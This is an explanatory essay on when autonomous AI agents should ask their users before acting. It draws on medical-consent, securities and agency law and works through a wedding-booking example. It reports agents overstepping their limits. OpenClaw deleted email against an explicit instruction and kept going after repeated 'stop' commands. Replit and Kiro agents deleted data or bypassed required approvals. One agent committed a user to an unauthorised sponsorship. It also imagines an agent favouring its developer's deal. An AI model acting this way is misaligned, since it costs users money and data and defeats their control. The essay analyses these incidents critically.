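# Which decisions an autonomous agent should escalate to its user

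## What does it mean for an agent to escalate a decision?

An AI agent uses software tools to act on its user's behalf, for example by sending email, buying tickets, editing files or deploying code. Before each action, it either goes ahead or escalates, which means it stops and leaves the decision to the user. The difficulty is escalating often enough to leave users the choices that belong to them, but not so often that the agent hands the work back. People faced the same difficulty when delegating to each other long before they delegated to software, so much of the thinking on it comes from the law of agency and medical ethics.

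An incident in February 2026 shows what can go wrong when an agent doesn't wait for approval. Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the exchange. Yue asked the agent to check another inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting anyway. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. Between 6:01 and 6:03 she told it three times to stop, finally typing "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept issuing commands to clear out everything old. She had to run to the computer that hosted it, where, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she killed the running processes.

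Accounts of the damage differ. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. Landymore, in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes a later message in which the agent said it had trashed and archived "hundreds of emails".

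Yue explained that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the history of a long session to make room for more. She said the condensed history no longer contained her instruction. This is probably right, but she had also earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files, and she acknowledged that she might have missed one. The agent apologized and wrote that it remembered her instruction and had violated it, but this doesn't settle the cause, because it was replying to a question from Yue about that instruction.

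This case was easy in one respect. Yue had explicitly said that nothing should happen without her approval, so the agent did not have to judge whether deleting mail was important enough to ask about. Most requests include no such instruction, and the agent has to work out which actions need the user's approval.

### Agents, users and authority

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, defines an AI agent as a system that perceives inputs from its environment, reasons over them with some autonomy, and acts toward goals its user has specified. Acting separates an agent from a chatbot that only makes suggestions, since a person can ignore a bad suggestion before it has any effect. Lawyers also use "agent" for a person who acts on behalf of another. Here, "human agent" means that person, and "agent" alone means the software.

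The user is the person on whose behalf and under whose authority the agent acts, known in law as the principal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a framework for developers, defines "user" more broadly, as any entity, human or AI, that issues the initial request. The broad sense suits engineers who build systems of many agents, but it obscures where permission comes from. If a travel-booking program passes part of a job to a second program, the second program gets its request from software, which cannot grant more permission than the person gave it.

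An agent's scope of authority is the set of actions its user has authorised, expressly or by implication. It is usually smaller than the set of actions the agent can perform. OpenClaw had the access to delete Yue's mail, but it was authorised only to read the mail and make suggestions. Implied authority is harder to determine. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel has presumably authorised it to search for hotels and fill in a name. Someone who asks it to "clean up my desktop" has probably not authorised it to delete every file there. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, uses this misunderstanding as a warning.

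OpenAI asks for a "scope of autonomy" that agent and user both understand. It covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user will accept (such as spending money or accessing data), and the points at which the agent must pause for clarification or approval. The agent may not step outside this scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest. It can only report the problem and seek a wider scope. These rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other subjects.

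An agent can have reason to check with its user even before doing what the user asked, when it may be wrong about what the request covers. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional email, the kind of task that went wrong for Yue. OpenAI still wants the agent to show the user the list of newsletters first and offer to archive the promotional messages instead, because a mistake would be hard to undo.

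To escalate is to stop before an action and hand the decision to the user. Yue could watch the commands on her phone as the agent ran them, but this only informed her and didn't give her the decision. A report after the action is even further from escalation, because it comes too late for the user to prevent the action. Wang and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted an entrepreneur's production database, the live data of a working service, and then accurately reported that it had done so "without permission".

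How often an agent escalates depends partly on its design. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent can still have low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each step. These levels describe how involved the user is in general, but they don't identify which decisions the user should have a say in, and the framework lists "When should an agent consult the user?" among its open questions.

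### Permission, information and refusal

An agent may stop to ask its user something because it lacks a fact or because it lacks authority. An agent that finds two files named final_report.pdf and asks which one the user means is asking an information question. "May I permanently delete this file?" is a permission question. The agent may know everything about the file, including that nobody has opened it for years, and still lack the authority to delete it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) builds this distinction into a test of when agents should ask.

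An agent can often answer an information question without the user, by comparing the dates of the two reports or checking which one the user attached to yesterday's email. Better search and memory should make such questions rarer, but they help less with permission questions. Even if an agent is very confident that its user would agree to a deletion, the user has not yet agreed. One of the main disputes about escalation is how far a good prediction may stand in for consent.

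A single question often mixes a request for information with a request for approval. "Should I send the report to the client?" may mean that the agent does not know which client, does not know whether the report is final, or wants approval before anything leaves the company. A user who replies "yes" has answered only the last of these.

Refusing is different from asking for permission or for missing facts. An agent refuses when it should not perform an action for some other reason, most obviously because the action would harm someone. The user's approval settles a question of permission, but it doesn't remove the reason for a refusal. If an agent refuses to delete a file when it should have asked, it takes the decision away from the user, as it would by deleting the file without asking, although the refusal at least preserves the file.

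### Why an agent cannot always ask, or never ask

An agent would not need to choose which decisions to escalate if it asked its user before every action or before none. Wang and colleagues observe that practitioners often have to choose between options close to these extremes, either letting the agent run and report at the end or reviewing and approving each step.

An agent that never asks has to guess wherever its instructions have gaps. Many guesses are harmless and easy to correct, but others do harm that is hard or impossible to undo. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's agent Kiro, while working on a bug, used the extra permissions of an engineer to change a live system without getting approval from two people, as Amazon required. The change took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Fuller instructions at the start would reduce the guessing, but a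 user who had to foresee every choice would have to do most of the thinking the task involves.

Asking before every action "defeats the purpose of having an agent", in Pochampally's words, and OpenAI adds that people who must confirm trivial actions may fall into the habit of confirming all of them. It is also unclear what counts as an action for software. Booking one flight can involve dozens of page loads, clicks and form entries. OpenAI counts even a web request as a side effect when it carries sensitive data, and notes that generating text may use up the user's time and money. Someone still has to write an escalation rule that specifies which of these events the agent should ask about.

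Many small approvals do not add up to one large one. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that users authorise tasks while agents make choices one operation at a time, so a record might show 47 approvals without showing where they were leading. The argument is strongest for long technical jobs, where a user cannot easily tell what a single command contributes. It is weaker for a purchase, where one screen can show most of what is at stake.

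Pochampally's test of 149 short scenarios gives a rough measure of both policies. Always acting matched the majority view of three human annotators 46.3% of the time, and always asking matched it 47.7% of the time. The rates are close because the annotators divided the scenarios almost evenly between acting and asking, so neither rate shows how often the policy would fail in ordinary use.

Companies that sell agents have mostly settled on something in between, where the agent asks the user before one class of action. Claude Code, a programming agent, can read files in its working directory freely but must by default get approval before it changes code or systems, according to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. Shopping agents usually ask before paying. OpenAI's release notes (2026) describe a wallet for ChatGPT, introduced in November, with which the user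 reviews the merchant, items, total and card before authorising each purchase. The payment network Visa also expects that consumers will at first approve most purchases by agents through a notification, Fortune (2026) reported. These rules are easy to understand and enforce, but even an ordinary errand can raise doubts about whether they cover the right actions.

### A trip to a wedding

Suppose that a user tells an agent to book the family's trip to a wedding for under $3,000. The agent knows where and when the wedding takes place. It has a saved payment card, the family's passport details and access to the user's email. In the course of the job it meets five choices:

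- It has to pick a seat row.
- It finds a good fare that is non-refundable.
- One suitable flight leaves on a Saturday.
- A reseller that the agent has not used before offers the tickets, and its site asks for the family's passport numbers.
- It could write to the host of the wedding to say when the family will arrive, a message that nobody requested.

Every option fits the budget, and the user's instruction mentions none of them.

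The errand is realistic. Dent (2026), in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, reported the launch in September of an agent that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. But United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for people, as Stoltz (2026) explained in November in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*. The user cannot lift the airline's ban by giving the agent permission.

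An approval step at payment would catch only part of this. The user would see the merchant and the total but might not see the refund terms, and the agent might already have entered the passport numbers. The message to the host is free, so it would never reach a payment screen. Agreeing on a scope beforehand helps more but still leaves gaps. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the agent reads back the dates, the hotel's location, a budget of $4,000, the account to use and a 24-hour deadline for the reservations, and states its assumption that the traveller prefers non-stop flights. The summary doesn't cover refunds or which websites may receive the traveller's personal details.

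The agent could also put some of these choices to the user in more than one way. "Can everyone travel on Saturday?" is an information question, and "May I book the Saturday flight?" is a permission question about the same ticket. To choose between them, or to decide not to ask, the agent needs some account of which features make a choice the user's to settle, such as the money involved, how hard it is to undo, whether it exposes private details, and whether it involves other people. It also has to know whether the choice must matter to this family or to travellers in general, because the family may care about things most travellers wouldn't notice, and may not care about things most would want to hear about. Someone also has to judge which choices meet these criteria. The user could set rules before the trip, or the developer could build them into the product. If the agent has to judge during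 the task, each decision not to ask is one the user may never learn about.

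## What makes a fact or a choice material enough to require consent?

In the wedding example, the family cannot ask about a reseller or a refund condition that only the agent has seen. Patients depend on their doctors in a similar way. Medicine addresses this through informed consent, the principle that patients should decide on a treatment after learning what they need to know about it. Doctors cannot mention everything, so judges have had to work out which facts they must disclose. Lawyers call these facts material. British law long left this judgment largely to the medical profession, but in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) the UK Supreme Court replaced the profession's view with a test of what matters to patients.

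A surgeon who operates without the patient's agreement commits a battery, an unlawful touching, while one who has agreement but did not disclose a serious risk may instead be liable for negligence. In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia explained that patients validly consent once they know "in broad terms" what the procedure is, but that their choice is meaningless without relevant information and advice. An agent can make either mistake. If it deletes email its user told it not to touch, it acts without consent. If it buys non-refundable tickets for a user who just asked for tickets, it has consent in broad terms, but the user may not have known about that restriction.

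### From the doctor's custom to the patient's decision

The older British rule comes from Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee, a 1957 case in which a patient sued over fractures he suffered during electroconvulsive therapy, complaining in part that nobody had warned him of the risk. The judge told the jury that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would act differently. This makes sense for diagnosis and treatment, where competent doctors often disagree, but it also means that a doctor is not negligent for failing to warn a patient if enough respected colleagues would have done the same.

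Most American courts similarly required doctors to tell patients whatever other doctors customarily told theirs. The D.C. Circuit rejected this rule in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury was nineteen and had severe back pain. In 1959 a neurosurgeon, William Spence, removed part of one of Canterbury's vertebrae without telling him that the operation could paralyse him. When Canterbury's mother asked by telephone whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation." The day after the surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. Spence testified that paralysis follows about 1 percent of these operations even without a fall. He thought it was bad practice to tell patients this because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

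The trial judge had ended the case before the jury could consider it, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial. Its judges doubted that doctors had a real custom about disclosing risks, and objected that a rule based on custom would let the doctor make the patient's decision. They held that a doctor must disclose what the patient needs to know to choose. A "risk or cluster of risks" is material when a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably consider it significant to the decision.

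The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, first considered the question in *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (1985). Mrs Sidaway had spinal surgery to relieve recurrent pain in her neck, shoulder and arm. The operation carried a 1 to 2 percent risk of damage to the spinal column and nerve roots, and it left her severely disabled. She lost her case, but the High Court of Australia later pointed out that she would have lost under any rule, because no reliable evidence showed that the surgeon had failed to warn her.

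The judges in Sidaway disagreed about what the rule should be. Lord Diplock applied Bolam to warnings without reservation. Lord Bridge mostly agreed, but thought a judge could still require disclosure when it was obviously necessary, as with a 10 percent risk of a stroke. Lord Scarman rejected the doctors' standard altogether. He argued that a patient may have "circumstances, objectives, and values" unknown to the doctor that could lead to a different decision from the one medical considerations alone would suggest.

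In Rogers, Australia's highest court followed Lord Scarman's approach. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at age nine. Christopher Rogers, an eye surgeon, advised an operation that would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore much of its sight. The operation did not help the right eye, and it set off sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation of the other eye, so Whitaker lost the sight in her left eye too. The condition occurs in about one in 14,000 such operations, or slightly more often after an old injury like hers.

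Rogers testified that the danger had not come to mind. But he knew how much his patient worried about her good eye. She had questioned him "incessantly" about complications, and the day before the operation she asked whether something could be put over the eye to protect it. The High Court of Australia upheld her award of more than $800,000.

The risk in Montgomery was much larger. Nadine Montgomery was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies bigger. During her pregnancy in 1999, she told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan knew that diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the mother's pelvis, but did not mention it. She thought that serious injury to the baby was very unlikely and that if she raised the subject,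 "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she considered against the mothers' interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck. He had too little oxygen for twelve minutes and developed cerebral palsy.

Two Scottish courts applied Bolam and ruled against Montgomery. The UK Supreme Court reversed them. It held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives to the treatment they recommend. In the circumstances of the particular case, a risk is material if either of two people "would be likely to attach significance" to it:

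- "a reasonable person in the patient's position" (the reasonable-person standard), or
- "the particular patient", if the doctor "is or should reasonably be aware" of this (the individual standard).

The individual standard came from Rogers. The judges in Canterbury had adopted only the reasonable-person standard because they thought doctors could hardly know what each patient considered important.

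McLellan's reason for staying silent counted against her, because if she expected patients to choose differently once they knew of the risk, she already knew that the risk mattered to their decision. Likewise, an agent that predicts its user would say no has a strong reason to ask.

A patient also does not have to ask the right question. Some doctors in Rogers would have disclosed the danger only to a patient who asked specifically whether surgery on one eye could affect the other. The Scottish courts had similarly dismissed Montgomery's worries as too general to require an answer. The UK Supreme Court called this "a reversal of logic", since patients who know least about the risks need the information most and are least able to ask for it. A user who has never heard of the reseller can't ask about it either, so the agent has to bring it up.

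### Small chances and missing alternatives

The undisclosed risks in these cases range from about 10 percent down to 1 in 14,000. The UK Supreme Court concluded that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages". Earlier American rulings, which the D.C. Circuit compared in a footnote, don't line up by percentage either:

| Chance | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Death, paralysis or other injury | Doctor had to disclose |
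| 1.5% | Loss of an eye | Doctor not liable |
| 1% | Loss of hearing | Doctor had to disclose |
| 1 in 250 to 1 in 500 | Perforated oesophagus | Doctor not liable |
| 1 in 800,000 | Aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow | Doctor not liable |

American courts did not all use the same test, which may explain some of the inconsistency. But even under a single test, a risk's significance would depend on the severity of the harm as well as its probability. The D.C. Circuit noted that a very small chance of death or serious disability may well be significant. The same event can also harm one person much more than another. Most people who lose an eye can still see with the other, but the loss left Whitaker almost totally blind. Her operation was also elective, so she could have avoided the danger by declining it and living as she had for nearly forty years.

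A doctor and a patient can also judge the same risk differently. In Wyatt v Curtis, a 2003 English case that the UK Supreme Court discussed, a pregnant woman had chickenpox, which carried about a 1 percent risk of significant brain damage to her baby. Lord Justice Sedley said that a doctor might consider that risk insubstantial, while the patient might notice that her illness had doubled the ordinary risk of a catastrophe.

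The probability also depends on which event one counts. In Montgomery, the Scottish courts looked at the risk of grave injury to the baby, which was about 1 in 500 for nerve damage affecting the arm and much smaller for cerebral palsy or death. The Supreme Court looked at the risk of shoulder dystocia, which was far more likely and was an emergency for the mother even if the baby was unharmed. An agent buying a plane ticket could make the Scottish courts' mistake by estimating the chance that the airline cancels the flight and overlooking the chance that the family needs to change its plans.

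The disclosure should include alternatives because a risk is hard to judge without them. Lady Hale, who agreed with the other judges in Montgomery, wrote that nobody can consider a procedure in isolation from its alternatives. A caesarean carried an extremely small risk for the mother and virtually none for the baby. If there had been no safer way to deliver the baby, Montgomery could have done little with a warning except prepare herself. Because a caesarean was available, a warning would have given her a choice. To make that choice, a patient needs to know both that an alternative exists and why it might be better.

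Patients also don't need to hear what they already know. The D.C. Circuit did not require doctors to disclose dangers that people of average sophistication understand, such as infection after surgery, or dangers that the particular patient has already discovered. But it rejected the idea that a doctor need disclose only the risks that would each make the patient refuse. Two risks might together change a decision that neither would change alone.

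### Which alternatives count?

A doctor who had to describe every conceivable treatment would overwhelm the patient. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court limited which treatments a doctor must mention. Mr McCulloch went into hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist did not offer him anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He went home and died of a cardiac arrest the next day. His family argued that she should have told him about the drugs. Some doctors would have prescribed them, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported her decision, and the court ruled unanimously that she had not been negligent.

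The Bolam test therefore still applies to deciding which treatments are reasonable. The UK Supreme Court gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor, with responsible professional support, considers four reasonable. The doctor must tell the patient about all four, not only the one the doctor prefers, and explain their advantages, disadvantages and material risks, but need not mention the other six. If doctors had to mention those too, the court reasoned, they would be presenting options they thought unsuitable, and fear of lawsuits could lead them to list everything. It agreed with the British Medical Association that too much information can be as unhelpful as too little.

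This division of labour suits agents fairly well. An agent searching for flights can discard those that land after the ceremony or exceed the budget, just as a doctor discards unsuitable treatments. If two of the remaining flights differ in a way that matters to the family, the agent should not hide one merely because it prefers the other. However, courts check a doctor's shortlist against professional opinion, and agents have no equivalent. Until developers or regulators set a shared standard for a competent search, users have little basis for judging whether an agent discarded an option for a good reason.

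An agent may also miss a fact altogether. The Court of Appeal considered a medical example in Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust, a 2018 case about long-term pain after a hysterectomy. Gynaecologists in 2008 did not understand that risk well enough for the law to require a warning. The court treated what the doctor knew or should have known as a matter of medical expertise, and whether the patient should have been told as a matter for the court. By this reasoning, an agent is not at fault for failing to mention a condition that the seller concealed, but never having opened the refund rules is hardly an excuse for failing to mention them.

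### What investors need to know

Securities law also has a test of materiality. It uses the standard of a reasonable investor because a company writes to thousands of shareholders at once and cannot adjust the message to each of them.

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *TSC Industries, Inc v. Northway, Inc*. TSC's shareholders had received a statement about a proposed acquisition by another company, National. The statement left out, among other things, that two of National's senior executives also held positions at TSC, and that an investment bank had written a letter with unfavourable information about the deal. An appeals court ruled that these omissions were material because it defined material facts as all those that a reasonable shareholder "might consider important."

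The Supreme Court thought this standard too low. According to LexPlug's summary, *TSC Indus. Inc. v. Northway Inc*, Justice Marshall's opinion requires a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must be likely to have significantly changed the "total mix" of information available. If "might" were enough, managers could protect themselves by burying shareholders in an "avalanche of trivial information".

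An agent that asked about everything its user might care about would cause the same problem, because almost any detail of a trip might matter to someone. Fewer details would matter to a reasonable traveller who already knows the budget and the destination, so an agent that asks only about those can decide the rest itself.

A fact can be material even if it concerns an event that may never happen. In Basic Inc. v. Levinson (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a company that had publicly denied being in merger talks while they were under way. The court judged materiality by weighing the probability of the event against its expected magnitude for the company, and rejected the argument that merger talks become material only once the parties have agreed on price and structure. Talks can therefore be material while a deal is still unlikely, since a merger can be the most important event for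 a small company. The same reasoning makes a 1 percent risk of paralysis matter to a patient.

As a shortcut, companies and their auditors have sometimes treated an error in the accounts as immaterial if it is below 5 percent. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999), the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned against relying on this threshold. A percentage may serve as a first step, but it offers no "safe harbor", as FindLaw's *Securities Litigation Alert* put it. The staff objected that size alone does not show what an error means to an investor. A small error can turn a loss into a profit or conceal that a company has missed analysts' expectations, the Journal of Accountancy (1999) reported.

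Small errors can also be material in combination. As Mondaq's *A Broader View of Materiality* explains, the SEC's staff expects companies and auditors to add up all misstatements in the accounts, even if they have found each one immaterial. This resembles Canterbury's "cluster of risks". In both settings, someone who checks items one at a time can approve each of them and miss their combined effect.

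### The test for an agent

For an agent, these rules mean that a choice is material if a reasonable person in the user's position, in the circumstances of the task, would be likely to find it significant in deciding whether the agent should go ahead. It is also material if the agent knows or should know that this particular user would. As in TSC, it is not enough that the person might find the choice significant, but the choice need not be one that would change the user's mind. The agent should consider the kind, likelihood and severity of any harm, what the user stands to gain, and the reasonable alternatives. It should also consider what the user already knows and what the agent has already done during the task.

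The non-refundable fare is probably material. Suppose it costs $1,600 and a refundable fare on the same flight costs $2,000. Paying the extra $400 is worthwhile on average only if the family has more than a 25 percent chance of cancelling. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss on the cheaper fare is only $80, so the agent can reasonably recommend it.

Even if the agent's recommendation is good, the family should make the choice. It could lose more than half its budget, a reasonable alternative exists, and it knows far more than the agent about whether a relative is ill or a job might interfere. McLellan too may have had sound medical reasons for preferring a vaginal delivery, but she still had to explain them to her patient and let the patient decide. So the agent should ask, and its question should include both prices and the refund terms. "May I book this flight for $1,600?" would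 not be enough, because a yes would give consent only in broad terms.

Other facts could change the answer. If the ticket cost $40, few travellers would want to hear about its refund terms. If every suitable flight were non-refundable, there would be less to decide, although the family might still prefer to wait or to buy insurance.

The passport numbers are material because of the kind of information they are, much as a small accounting error can be material if it hides a loss. Travellers expect to give passport details to an airline for an international flight, but not to an unfamiliar reseller. Once the reseller has the numbers, the family cannot take them back and may never find out who else obtained them. The chance of misuse may well be small, but the agent has little evidence to estimate it with. A reasonable traveller would probably want a say before the agent enters the numbers.

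The agent need not ask about a risk that it can avoid at no cost to the user. If the airline sells the same seats at the same price, the agent can buy them there and never send the numbers to the reseller. If the reseller is $300 cheaper, the agent should ask the family to choose between saving the money and protecting their privacy.

Choices that are immaterial individually but material together are harder to handle. Suppose four people take two flights each, and the agent pays $25 per person per flight for seats and $35 for bags. No single charge would justify a question, but together they come to $480, or 16 percent of the $3,000 budget. An agent that only compares each charge with a fixed limit will never stop to ask, so it needs to keep a running total. It should also estimate the extras before booking and ask about them as a group, because by the time the total becomes significant,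 it may already have spent most of the money.

### Where the analogy strains

A surgeon typically explains one procedure before it starts, but an agent may face hundreds of choices during a task, many of which arise only because of an earlier step. An agent that has not yet found the reseller cannot warn the user at the outset that the reseller will demand passport numbers. Risks also add up over a long task. If forty unrelated steps each carry a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. A surgeon can estimate the risk of a whole operation from thousands of earlier ones, but an agent rarely has comparable records for an unusual errand.

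The test also serves a different purpose for an agent than for a doctor. A doctor must get the patient's consent to surgery anyway, so materiality determines only what the doctor adds to that conversation. An agent would use it to decide whether to start a conversation at all. Hearing one more fact may take a patient a minute, but one more question may interrupt a user's other work or hold up the task for hours. The medical threshold could therefore be too low for many of an agent's choices, and materiality alone cannot settle when to ask.

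Legal cases are also a skewed sample. The D.C. Circuit noted that failing to disclose a risk has no legal consequence unless the risk materialises and harms the patient. Judges therefore hear from people who were told too little and then were harmed, but hardly ever from people who were told too much. McCulloch and TSC show that judges worry about excessive disclosure, but judges have had far less occasion to decide how much is too much. An agent's designer needs guidance about both errors, and the law offers much more of it on disclosing too little.

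The medical cases concern what happens to a person's body, and Lord Scarman described the patient's right to decide as a basic human right. Picking a seat row doesn't affect a person's body or a basic human right, which is a reason to let agents make many choices that doctors could not make for their patients.

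## Which decisions stay with the user whatever the stakes?

An agent has to judge whether it has the authority to make a decision as well as how much is at stake, because even a minor decision can belong to the user. A user who tells an agent not to buy anything keeps the decision about even a $3 city map. But an investor who gives a broker discretion to trade has handed over choices worth far more than a plane ticket. The closest precedents are the rules for people who act on behalf of others, including lawyers and surgeons.

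### What has the user authorised?

The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the standard American summary of the law on human agents. It is not legislation, but judges often rely on it. Section 8.09, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), requires human agents to act only within their actual authority and to obey the principal's lawful instructions. It has no exception for small oversteps.

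Under Section 2.02, a human agent has actual authority to do what the principal has designated or implied, and to perform acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a text for law students, gives the example of a driver who agrees to take a package across the country. The driver has implied authority to buy petrol on the principal's behalf because the package won't arrive without it.

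A human agent who knows what the principal means by an instruction must follow that meaning. Otherwise, the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant whose boss wants an urgent document delivered to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to do so, because the boss stressed urgency and did not mention price. In the version in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), the boss sets a limit of $100, and an assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the other $50. The extra $50 matters equally little to the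 boss in both versions, but in the second the boss has already decided against spending it.

Agents will often need implied authority to accept a seller's terms. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes Dye v. Tamko, in which a federal appeals court held homeowners to contract terms on a package of shingles. The homeowners had never seen the terms, but their roofers had ordered, opened and installed the shingles. In another case, discussed in Open Casebook, the court ruled that a tax and estate planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form. An agent that books a flight can likewise accept the airline's ordinary conditions, since nobody can fly without them, but not a clause that waives the user's unrelated legal claims.

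Authority can also end during a task. Under section 3.09, it ends when circumstances change so much that the human agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. If an autonomous agent reads in the user's email that the wedding has moved to another month, it can no longer rely on the instruction to book, even though nobody has withdrawn it.

Section 8.11, as quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), requires human agents to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know the principal would want to have, or that are material to their duties. Either reason is enough, much as a risk is material under Montgomery if it would matter to either a reasonable patient or the particular patient. Some facts can wait until the agent reports back. For example, an agent that changes an aisle seat to a window seat can mention it in the itinerary. But the agent should ask the user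 about the email with the new date at once, because it casts doubt on the agent's authority to continue.

The principal decides whether an agent may act with a conflict of interest, even if the amount is trivial and the task is clearly authorised. Human agents owe their principals loyalty, so they may not take a commission from the seller unless the principal consents. Under section 8.06, they must first disclose the material facts, and the consent must cover either a specific transaction or a type of transaction that the principal could expect. Desai and Riedl imagine an agent with permission to spend up to $450 on a record player. It buys one for $350 because its developer has a deal with the seller, although another seller offers the same model for $300. The user may be pleased to have spent $100 less than the limit, but never agreed to let the developer's interests affect the choice.

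### Do clients choose the ends and lawyers the means?

Lawyers need authority to make hundreds of small decisions in a single case, so their professional rules are a useful model for agents on long tasks. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2, which most states have adopted in some form, clients decide the objectives of the representation, and lawyers must consult them about the means. The decision to settle always belongs to the client, and a criminal defendant also decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify. Model Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to keep clients informed and to explain matters well enough for them to make these decisions.

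In Jones v. Barnes (1983), the US Supreme Court considered how far a client can direct the means a lawyer uses. David Barnes, who was appealing a robbery conviction, wanted his court-appointed lawyer to raise several arguments, but the lawyer thought them weak and left most of them out of his brief. The court ruled that the Constitution did not require him to include every reasonable argument his client wanted, because weak arguments can distract judges from strong ones. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that a lawyer should advise against a poor argument but make it if the client insists, since the client is the one who goes to prison.

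The lawyer in McCoy v. Louisiana (2018) went further. Robert McCoy faced the death penalty on charges of killing three members of his estranged wife's family. He insisted that he was innocent and had been out of the state. His lawyer, Larry English, considered the evidence overwhelming and told the jury that McCoy was the killer, hoping that candour would persuade them to spare his life. McCoy had told him not to, and protested in court. The jury sentenced him to death. The US Supreme Court ordered a new trial without requiring McCoy to show that English's admission had changed the result. The majority reasoned that whether to maintain one's innocence is a choice about the objective of a defence, not a strategy for reaching it.

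To the three dissenting judges, the admission looked like a tactic, because McCoy's lawyer, English, had conceded only that McCoy killed the victims and still denied that he had the intent required for first-degree murder. The disagreement exposes a weakness in the distinction between objectives and tactics, since the same act can fall under either, depending on how one describes the goal. Admitting the killings was a means, and possibly a sensible one, if McCoy's objective was to stay alive, but it defeated his objective if he wanted to clear his name. McCoy won because the court let him, and not his lawyer, describe the goal.

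The distinction also fails in the other direction, because users care about means too. According to the official comments on Rule 1.2, clients usually defer to lawyers on technical and tactical matters, but lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and possible harm to other people, even though neither is an objective of the case.

An agent can go badly wrong when it alone decides how to pursue its user's goal. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

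Sponsorship is a way to get into Davos, so a rule that gives the user the "what" and the agent the "how" seems to permit it. Yao notes that the ordinary language of authorisation can "point both ways" here, and suggests asking whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the agent and user shared or a route the agent chose and never showed him. This is a better test, but it needs a limit, because an agent also never shows its user most of the web pages it visits.

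The distinction between ends and means is therefore only a rough starting point. The agent can choose ordinary means, such as which site to search first. But the user should decide what the task is for, and should approve any means that create a new obligation, give up a right, or speak for the user to someone else on a matter the task does not cover. The Model Rules reserve similar decisions for clients. Settling a case gives up a claim, and pleading guilty gives up a trial and makes a statement that only the defendant can make. These decisions are usually important, but the client keeps them even when they are not, so a lawyer may not settle a $50 claim without permission, even if the offer is good.

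### What may an agent do when it cannot ask?

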